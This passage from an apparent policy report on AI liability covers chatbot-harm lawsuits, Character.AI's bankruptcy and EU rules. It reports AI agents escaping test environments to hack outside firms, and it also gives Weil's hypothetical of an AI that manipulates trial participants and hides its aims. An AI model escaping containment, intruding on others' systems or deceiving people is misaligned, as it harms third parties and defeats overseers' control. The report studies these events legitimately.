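On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies and OpenAI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate on 16 September, the day three more families' suits against Character.AI became public, and objected to chatbots whose memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". On 13 October California's governor signed a law that, from January 2026, would let people sue if they were injured because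 the operator of a companion chatbot had broken new safety rules. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

The next day Character.AI said that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It cited news reports and questions from regulators about the effect of such chats on teenagers, but did not mention the lawsuits. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms.

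### Whether a chatbot is a product

The maker of a defective product can be strictly liable for the harm it causes, but a service provider is usually liable only for negligence. Character Technologies therefore argued that its app was a service. It also argued that it owed Setzer no legal duty and that the First Amendment barred a claim over speech, as it had barred earlier suits over films and video games. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces these arguments. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company also argued that software is not a tangible good.

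On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected most of this. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the wrongful death claim and others continue (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). Google and the founders stayed in the case. She treated the app as a product when the defect was in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*). On that reasoning, a missing age check could be a product defect, but a single cruel remark by a character might not be.

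Conway also wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory and notes that the company had no automatic right to appeal at once. The parties then settled, so no appeal court reviewed her decision. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawsuits might destroy the AI industry.

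So the ruling raised the chance of liability but did not settle the law. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, thinks American courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. But he told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that negligence law could still push companies to test their systems better, as it has in computer security.

Lawsuits burden companies long before the law is settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that courts now ask whether particular features behave like the parts of an ordinary product. A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can demand a company's design records and internal tests, even if the company eventually wins. This part of the penalty arrives within a year or two, so it keeps much of the deterrent effect that a longer delay would remove.

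### OpenAI and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on 26 August. OpenAI admitted the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it launched on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress.

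Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. In one, the parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to the GPT-4o model (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Five of the first eight cases concerned suicides, of people aged 16 to 48. In four of them, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had broken a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that the conduct was already unlawful, although the statute's drafters did not have software in mind.

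OpenAI replied to the Raines in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

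The claims have since widened. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and brought a product liability suit (Meyer 2026, *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*). A woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a man who had been using ChatGPT. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In another case, parents say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

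On 16 October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The lawyers expect the San Francisco court to add the new suits to the joint proceedings. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

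### What came just before each change

| Date | Change to the service | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces time reminders and stricter content rules for minors | Garcia's suit, the same day |
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for minors and promises parental controls | Texas families' suit three days earlier; state inquiry the same day |
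| 29 April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an over-agreeable version of GPT-4o | Days of public complaints and mockery; no death suit yet |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls | Raine suit a week earlier |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces a system to estimate users' ages | Federal inquiry five days earlier; Senate hearing the same day |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors | New suits, federal inquiry, California law, and a Senate bill the day before |
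| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Twelve suits, most of them about that model |

Three of the seven changes came within a week of a suit and before any new law, so lawsuits evidently made the companies act sooner, or at least announce changes sooner. The Character.AI ban followed so many events that nobody outside the company can tell which of them caused it. The ban took effect five weeks before the California law did, which fits the idea that a company will respond to a law with a set start date. But the California law did not require a ban, while the Senate bill would have.

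Judge Conway's ruling is a cleaner test, because it made damages more likely without bringing news of another death. Character.AI announced no comparable restriction in the five months after the ruling. This suggests that the company was reacting more to public attention than to legal risk, although its lawyers may already have expected to lose the motion.

Meta is a rough comparison. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and a senator opened an inquiry. Within weeks Meta was restricting what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. No family is publicly known to have sued Meta by then over a child's suicide linked to its chatbots. Its managers may have been watching the suits against other companies, but bad publicity and a political inquiry seem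 to have been enough to prompt these changes.

Requests from officials sometimes achieve less than lawsuits. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies to adopt a detailed list of protections for the public. Meyer, a former federal technology official who wants more lawsuits, writes that the companies appear to have largely ignored it.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the lawsuits, shows how strongly customer demand can counteract the pressure from litigation. The company replaced the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because many of them complained. It remained available for more than five months after the Raines sued. OpenAI withdrew it only when few people still used it, about 0.1% of users each day according to the company.

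The law of evidence may also affect how readily companies make such changes and how they describe them. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, because doing so could discourage repairs. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not cover strict liability claims. A company sued there may worry that a new safeguard will help the plaintiffs prove the old design was defective.

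### Whether the changes reduced harm

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In October 2025 it reported that clinicians reviewing responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from its new model than from GPT-4o. The result is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself, and better answers do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. It also estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Many would have been at risk without ChatGPT, so researchers could learn little about its effect from a count of deaths among users unless they could compare them with similar people who did not use it.

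The parental controls protect only teenagers whose parents set them up, and a teenager can open a second account. Character.AI's ban should do more, since it removed the activity the families blamed. But its effect depends on how well the company identifies minors, and a teenager who loses one chatbot may move to another with fewer safeguards. Neither company has shown that fewer of its users now hurt themselves.

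### The bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

Character.AI's largest problem was probably its operating losses. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites 404 Media's report of figures from the chief executive's court declaration. Computing cost the company $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, despite cutting staff and ending development of its own large models. With losses like these, it would have needed new investors even if nobody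 had sued. The lawsuits may have scared some investors away, but the bankruptcy does not show that damages ruined the company.

At an auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

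### What the families can expect

People suing a bankrupt company for a death normally rank with its other unsecured creditors, after lenders with a claim on particular assets and after the costs of the bankruptcy. The company did not explain in its October filings how it would treat the lawsuits, so only a rough estimate is possible.

The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If the company kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month from its filing until the planned closing on 31 December, it would use up $21 million to $24 million, leaving about half of the cash before lawyers and bankers were paid. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. On these assumptions, unsecured creditors would receive less than half of what they are owed, and possibly far less. Cash the company already held would increase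 their share, while secured debts or large new awards would reduce it.

The families who settled in January are better placed if they have already been paid, because a bankruptcy court generally does not reverse ordinary payments made more than 90 days before the filing. Insurance may cover some of the other claims. Claimants who can show that Google shared responsibility may do best, since the bankruptcy does not normally protect a solvent co-defendant.

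### What the buyer takes on

The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The contract the buyer signed on 16 November, before the auction raised the price, also requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" from before the sale closes. A family whose child died in 2024 could therefore probably not recover anything from the app's new owner. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, adds that the contract does not commit the buyer to any safety or privacy rules after the sale.

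As the new operator, the buyer would be responsible for harm it causes. But the buyer was created only on 13 November, as a subsidiary of an investment fund, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Someone who won a lawsuit against the buyer could normally collect from its assets but not the fund's, as with a tanker company that owns a single ship.

State officials had more success than private claimants in shaping the sale. In October, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general were objecting to the transfer of chat records from more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company now says, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section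 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that the buyer will receive no accounts or data of users under 18. It also says safety has remained a priority throughout and the buyer will maintain its standards.

### Damages as a threat to a company with little money

Character.AI went further than OpenAI to keep minors away from open-ended chat. Because of the judgment-proof problem, one would expect Character.AI to take less care, since it was losing money every month while OpenAI could raise billions. But the ban may have cost Character.AI little, because minors held only about a tenth of its American accounts. The company also needed investors and app stores to keep dealing with it, and any of them could have left long before a verdict.

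The people who had made the important decisions had less to lose. In August 2024, six months after Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology. The deal bought out the company's investors and took both founders back to Google. There is no evidence that anyone arranged it to avoid liability, but it left most of the company's value unavailable to anyone who later won a claim against Character.AI. To recover any of that money, a plaintiff would have to prove a case against Google or the founders personally, as Garcia set out to do.

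## The European Union's dated liability rules for software and AI

The European Union has settled by statute whether a chatbot is a product, a question American courts still dispute. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective software, including AI. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and gave national governments until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law. Companies therefore had two years' notice of a new liability with a fixed starting date.

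The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covered products released "after 9 December 2026" and kept the 1985 directive in force for products released before that day. Read literally, neither law covered a product released on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December", which brought products released on 9 December under the new directive.

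### What a company has to pay for

Software counts as a product whether customers install it, buy it inside a device or use it over the internet. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian developer's guide for small businesses, adds that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers. The rules still apply to a company that gives a program away as part of its business. The only software they exempt is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

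An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release, so a company probably cannot escape liability by blaming what its AI learned from users.

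The defence most likely to help AI developers is that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A manufacturer that proves this escapes liability. Developers may use the defence frequently, because they often cannot predict what a new model will do. But it depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company that skipped an available test cannot plead its own ignorance. Countries can also drop the defence. Finland's bill does so, while Germany and most others keep it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

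Some operators are liable too. A company that sells another firm's AI agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Januschewsky thinks a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not. The developer of a model inside someone else's product can be liable alongside the seller if a defect in the model caused the harm. This makes it harder for a large developer to leave dangerous uses to small firms that cannot pay damages.

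The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose systems were damaged by an AI agent would have to rely on other law. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not change JPMorgan's practice, reported by ActuIA, of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability for harm the directive covers.

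The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) warn their members in *Product liability extended* that the directive also removes ceilings on damages. Germany's previous law capped a manufacturer's liability for injuries from a single defect at €85 million. Removing the cap makes no difference to a company without the assets to pay a judgment, and the directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. It only allows governments to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

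### Evidence, presumptions and updates

An outsider can rarely show what went wrong inside an AI model. The directive therefore lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

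Hiding a bad test result therefore carries a penalty of its own, although a company that never ran the test has nothing to disclose.

Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal role, if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" proving it because the technology is complex. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

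Companies dislike the vagueness of that last rule. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a Brussels business group asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Finland and Sweden have left "excessive" out of their bills, which may make the presumption easier to use there. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers who mostly write for corporate defendants, expect claimants to look for the countries with the lowest thresholds. That may work less often than the lawyers fear, because EU rules usually apply the law of the victim's home country if the company sold the product there.

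The directive also extends liability beyond the day of sale. A manufacturer that can still update its software is liable for defects that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. But a court cannot call a product defective solely because the company later released a better version. A chatbot company in Europe therefore has less reason than one in California to fear that adding a safeguard will help prove its old design defective.

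### One lawnmower before the date and one after

Suppose a German company makes a robot lawnmower that uses a camera and an AI model to avoid people. It supplies one mower to a shop on 1 December 2026 and another on 15 December. In April 2027 it sends both mowers a faulty update that stops them recognising people lying on the grass. Each mower injures its owner's hand and destroys a €300 pair of headphones.

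The owner of the second mower can use the new law. The company cannot object that the mower was safe when it left the factory, because the company controlled the update. Driving over a person is an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect, and cuts are the kind of injury such a defect typically causes. She can recover compensation for her hand and the price of the headphones.

The old law applies to the first mower. Its owner can also sue without proving fault, but the company has a good defence if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the mower. She would then have to prove negligence, or argue that the update was a separate software product released after the cutoff date. She has no right to the new disclosure order or presumptions. Her headphones are worth less than the €500 that claimants must bear themselves under the old law.

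The date she bought the mower doesn't matter, because supplying it to a shop for resale already places it on the market. The old law would apply even if she had bought it on Christmas Eve.

The cutoff date is harder to apply to a chatbot that launched in 2022 and gets a new model in 2027. The company could argue that it placed the service on the market in 2022, and an injured user could reply that the new model is a new product. The directive's articles do not directly settle the question, but they restart the ten-year deadline for claims after a substantial modification, which supports the user.

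### Late governments

Many governments were not ready. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer count by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafted bills, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October, the first full overhaul of German product liability since 1989. At least four of the 27 countries have therefore finished, and probably more, because Slovakia and the Netherlands were also close to adoption.

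Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October and took comments until 12 November. Five days before the EU deadline, Januschewsky could find no government bill. The draft would cover products released after 8 December. If parliament passes the law in the spring, it will have to either apply the law to products already released or leave a gap of several months.

Someone injured in a country that has missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law cannot sue the company under the directive itself, because a directive binds governments and does not by itself impose duties on private companies. She can sue under the existing national law, which judges must, after the deadline, interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. A court could perhaps read "product" to include an app, but it could hardly create a disclosure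 procedure that the national law lacks.

If that fails, she can seek damages from the state. The EU's Court of Justice established this right in *Francovich* in 1991, and later held that failing to take any measures by the deadline is a serious enough breach to support a claim. She would still have to show that the delay caused her loss. The claim may compensate her, but because taxpayers would pay, it would not increase the penalty the company expects.

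The Commission can also take governments that miss the deadline to court. It first sends a formal letter and usually gives them two months to reply, as it did in September over several other directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The process can take years. Lanphear and colleagues expect most late governments to copy the directive's text, which would be quick.

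### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue over someone's fault, including an operator's. It would have helped them obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It could have covered losses outside the Product Liability Directive, such as those of a job applicant unlawfully rejected by a hiring program.

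The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a renewed debate in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

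Kokalari is right that the EU regulates AI heavily, but the AI Act mainly sets rules for companies and fines those that break them, and the fines do not go to victims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps, including how to divide responsibility among the several companies behind one AI system.

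### The AI Act's dates

The AI Act became law in August 2024 with a timetable spread over three years.

| Original date | What was due to start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | In force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | In force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | In force |
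| 2 August 2026 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Delayed; the Commission had proposed December 2027 at the latest |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | The Commission proposed August 2028 at the latest |

The Commission proposed the delays in November 2025, in a package called the digital omnibus. Kokalari led the parliament's work on it. Stanciuc reports that the package weakened the Act and postponed a core part of it.

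The postponement probably weakens the Product Liability Directive too. A claimant can get a presumption of defect by showing that a product broke a mandatory safety rule, but only if that rule already applies. Someone hurt by a high-risk AI system in 2027 may have to prove the defect another way.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand information about them, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the banned uses, national authorities can impose fines of up to 7% or €35 million. A developer with yearly sales of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million under the 3% limit. It could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem does not arise, but the fine is small compared with the worst harms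 people fear from AI.

### The first investigations

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations that summer. The cases could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

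The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's scope in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The companies could also object that fines would be retroactive, but this argument is fairly weak, as it was against the war crimes charges at Nuremberg. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, though the duties had already applied for almost a year. The research exemption is a much better defence.

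### Advice to companies and what companies did

Two years of notice gave companies time to redesign products, renegotiate contracts, buy insurance or change release dates. Lawyers and trade bodies told them to do much of this. Reed Smith advised clients to locate their test records, specify in contracts who must supply safety updates, and check that their insurance covered data loss and psychological injury. Such advice is not evidence that any company acted on it, and law firms profit from making new rules sound urgent.

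Some of the advice could reduce what victims learn. Reed Smith warned that companies in many EU countries cannot keep their in-house lawyers' advice confidential, and recommended steps to protect legal analysis. A company might respond by having outside lawyers handle its most worrying safety findings.

With less than four months left, Reed Smith also told clients to move from "awareness to implementation". This suggests that many had not yet prepared, although a firm that sells help with preparation would be inclined to think so.

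There is less evidence of what companies and developers have actually done. JPMorgan's terms make customers bear losses caused by an AI agent, but these are financial losses, which the directive does not cover, so the terms cannot be a response to it. Januschewsky knew when the new rules would apply and did not rush to start before then. He planned to begin testing his own email app with outside users in mid-December, days after that date. However, he is only one developer with a small app, and he may not have finished it in time to start earlier.

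Companies seldom announce that they have cancelled a feature or raised their insurance cover, so a lack of public examples does not mean that nothing changed. A better test would compare releases in Europe and elsewhere. If companies feared the new liability, they would probably have brought European launches forward to early December, or released some AI products only outside the EU. The AI Act and privacy law could also explain part of the difference. Better evidence may come by December 2030, when the Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance.

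### Whether companies still believe the dates

Unlike the Allies in 1943, the EU already has the power to punish, but a company has to estimate how likely a rule is to survive until its starting date.

A company may put off preparing for an EU rule even when it thinks the rule will probably start on schedule. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing costs €10 million and being unprepared when the rule starts costs €15 million. A company sure of the date will prepare. If it sees a 40% chance that the EU will postpone or drop the rule, waiting has an expected cost of €9 million (60% of €15 million), so it will wait.

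Recent events have given companies reason for such doubt. The EU postponed the high-risk rules after companies had begun to prepare for them, and the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive. *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (Rühl, 2026) describes how the EU also revised its directive on human rights in supply chains in 2026 and removed the duty on governments to make companies liable for violations. Companies that waited saved money in these cases, and those that lobbied for delay have reason to try again.

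The Product Liability Directive is more believable than the high-risk rules of the AI Act, whose dates the EU has already shown it will move under pressure. The EU changed the directive's date by only one day, and brought it forward. Governments that are late in adopting the directive have weakened it for a time in their own countries, but they must eventually adopt nearly the same rules, and a company selling across Europe already faces them in Germany. It would gain little by keeping a less safe version of its software for Austria.

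## The July 2026 AI break-ins and the competing liability bills

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of at least one other company. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed at the time, and Meta made a similar disclosure in August, according to Slabe. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by the end of September.

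The known damage was small. But the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and it was unclear whether the companies were legally responsible.

### No lawsuit and no clear offence

Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face partnered with it to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Hugging Face may also have recovered its losses privately. Damages deter only if victims are willing to claim them, and the businesses that a large AI developer harms will often be its customers or partners.

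Prosecutors had a different problem, because American and English law both generally require a human being with a guilty mind before a company can be held responsible for a crime, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. In American law, a company is responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, while in English law its liability depends mainly on its senior managers. Slabe also cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not even require OpenAI to report the incident.

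A negligence claim would have been more promising. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Plaintiffs' lawyers can spend months seeking such an admission, but OpenAI published this one even though the main victim had not sued.

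State officials moved faster than private claimants. On 4 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). They also demanded that it stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Alabama, one of the states involved, issued a subpoena on 24 August, which its Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's law on deceptive trade practices. That law fits the case poorly because it protects consumers, and the experimental model was not on sale to consumers.

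California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and issued a subpoena around the start of October. He said that developers have a legal responsibility to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, even during testing, and that those who fail "can and should be held legally accountable". His statement is an advance warning to every other developer. As with the letters to taxpayers, Bonta is threatening only to enforce existing law, but it is less clear to developers than to taxpayers which law they would be breaking. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly stepping up an inquiry into several developers, and European investigations were in preparation.

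### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company moved staff to security and safety work and restricted internet access for risky experiments. It began requiring automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests in which they use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Anthropic also temporarily paused some training, according to Kahn (2026).

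These steps cost the companies more than most of the changes chatbot companies made after families sued them, and no court ordered them. A company that has lost control of its agents has good reason to fix the problem whatever the law says. The attorneys general may have added to the pressure, but we cannot infer from the pause that fear of liability caused it. The pause was temporary, and OpenAI has since released the Astra models it was preparing at the time.

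In late September, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House more internal oversight and independent audits, but the agreement is not binding. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the companies still had to make the commitments more specific.

### Six proposals compared

The law professor Gabriel Weil set out his plan for punitive damages in 2024. The other proposals date from 2026 and include a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and Slabe's proposed criminal offence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and a British member of parliament has introduced a similar ban. An Illinois senator proposed to protect developers from liability.

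| Proposal | Who is covered | For what | Standard and defence | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | The people or companies responsible for the AI system | Harm that could easily have been a catastrophe | Strict; care is no defence | Compensation, plus damages for the larger risk | Academic proposal |
| Model strict-liability bill | Developers of the most powerful models | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Strict; it is no defence that the AI acted on its own | Compensation; civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for infrastructure | Template for states; not known to be law anywhere |
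| Failure-to-prevent offence | A company that developed and deployed the AI | Harm above a threshold still to be set | Guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions | Conviction and court orders | Published essay; no bill |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Any person or organisation | Building or deploying superintelligence, or breaking a pause on other advanced AI | The act is enough; no harm needed | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced 3 September; lapses in January unless passed |
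| British superintelligence bill | Those who develop superintelligence | Breaking a ban on development | The act is enough; no harm needed | Possible large fines or imprisonment | Private member's bill; very unlikely to pass |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of the most powerful models | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | No liability unless intentional or reckless, if safety documents are published | None; it removes damages | Stalled since 22 May |

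### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Making a company pay for a catastrophe has little effect on it once the harm exceeds its assets. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes making it pay earlier, when its AI has done limited harm that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The court would award them compensation and also make the company pay for the risk it took with a system that would deceive people, since a more cunning one might have hidden its aims until it could do far more damage.

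The company in the earlier example had $50 billion, and its model had a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. It refused a $100 million precaution because its expected liability was only $50 million, since it could never pay for the other $450 billion of harm. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a near miss is twenty times as likely as the catastrophe, or a 2% chance, and that the precaution would prevent both.

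punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × harm the company could not pay for) ÷ chance of a near miss

= (0.001 × $450 billion) ÷ 0.02 = $22.5 billion

The company can pay that. Its expected liability rises by 2% of $22.5 billion, or $450 million, to $500 million. This equals the expected harm to society, so the company now has a financial reason to spend the $100 million.

The scheme depends on near misses being common. If there were only five for each catastrophe, the formula would require damages of $90 billion, more than the company has. The company would then expect to lose $300 million in total, which is still enough to justify the precaution in this example but well below the true risk. Weil makes the same point by comparing 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe with ten. With 1,000, damages could account for a harm 1,000 times as large as the most an insurer would cover. At the $10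 billion insurance limit he has mentioned elsewhere, that harm would be $10 trillion, compared with $100 billion for ten warning shots.

Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil concedes that this needs better methods and wants technical researchers to develop them. In the example, a judge who thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.01% would set damages at a tenth of the amount.

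American law presents further obstacles. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would impose them on careful companies too. A state legislature could change that rule, but not the constitutional limit on the size of punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, although it has sometimes also considered the harm that might have occurred. If Hugging Face had sued and proved losses of $10 million, a figure invented for illustration, punitive damages of $22.5 billion would have been 2,250 times its compensation.

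The July break-ins fit Weil's description of a near miss well, and OpenAI called them a "warning shot". But punitive damages require a plaintiff, and the main victim chose to work with OpenAI. A workable version of Weil's proposal might have to let a public official claim them.

### The model bill

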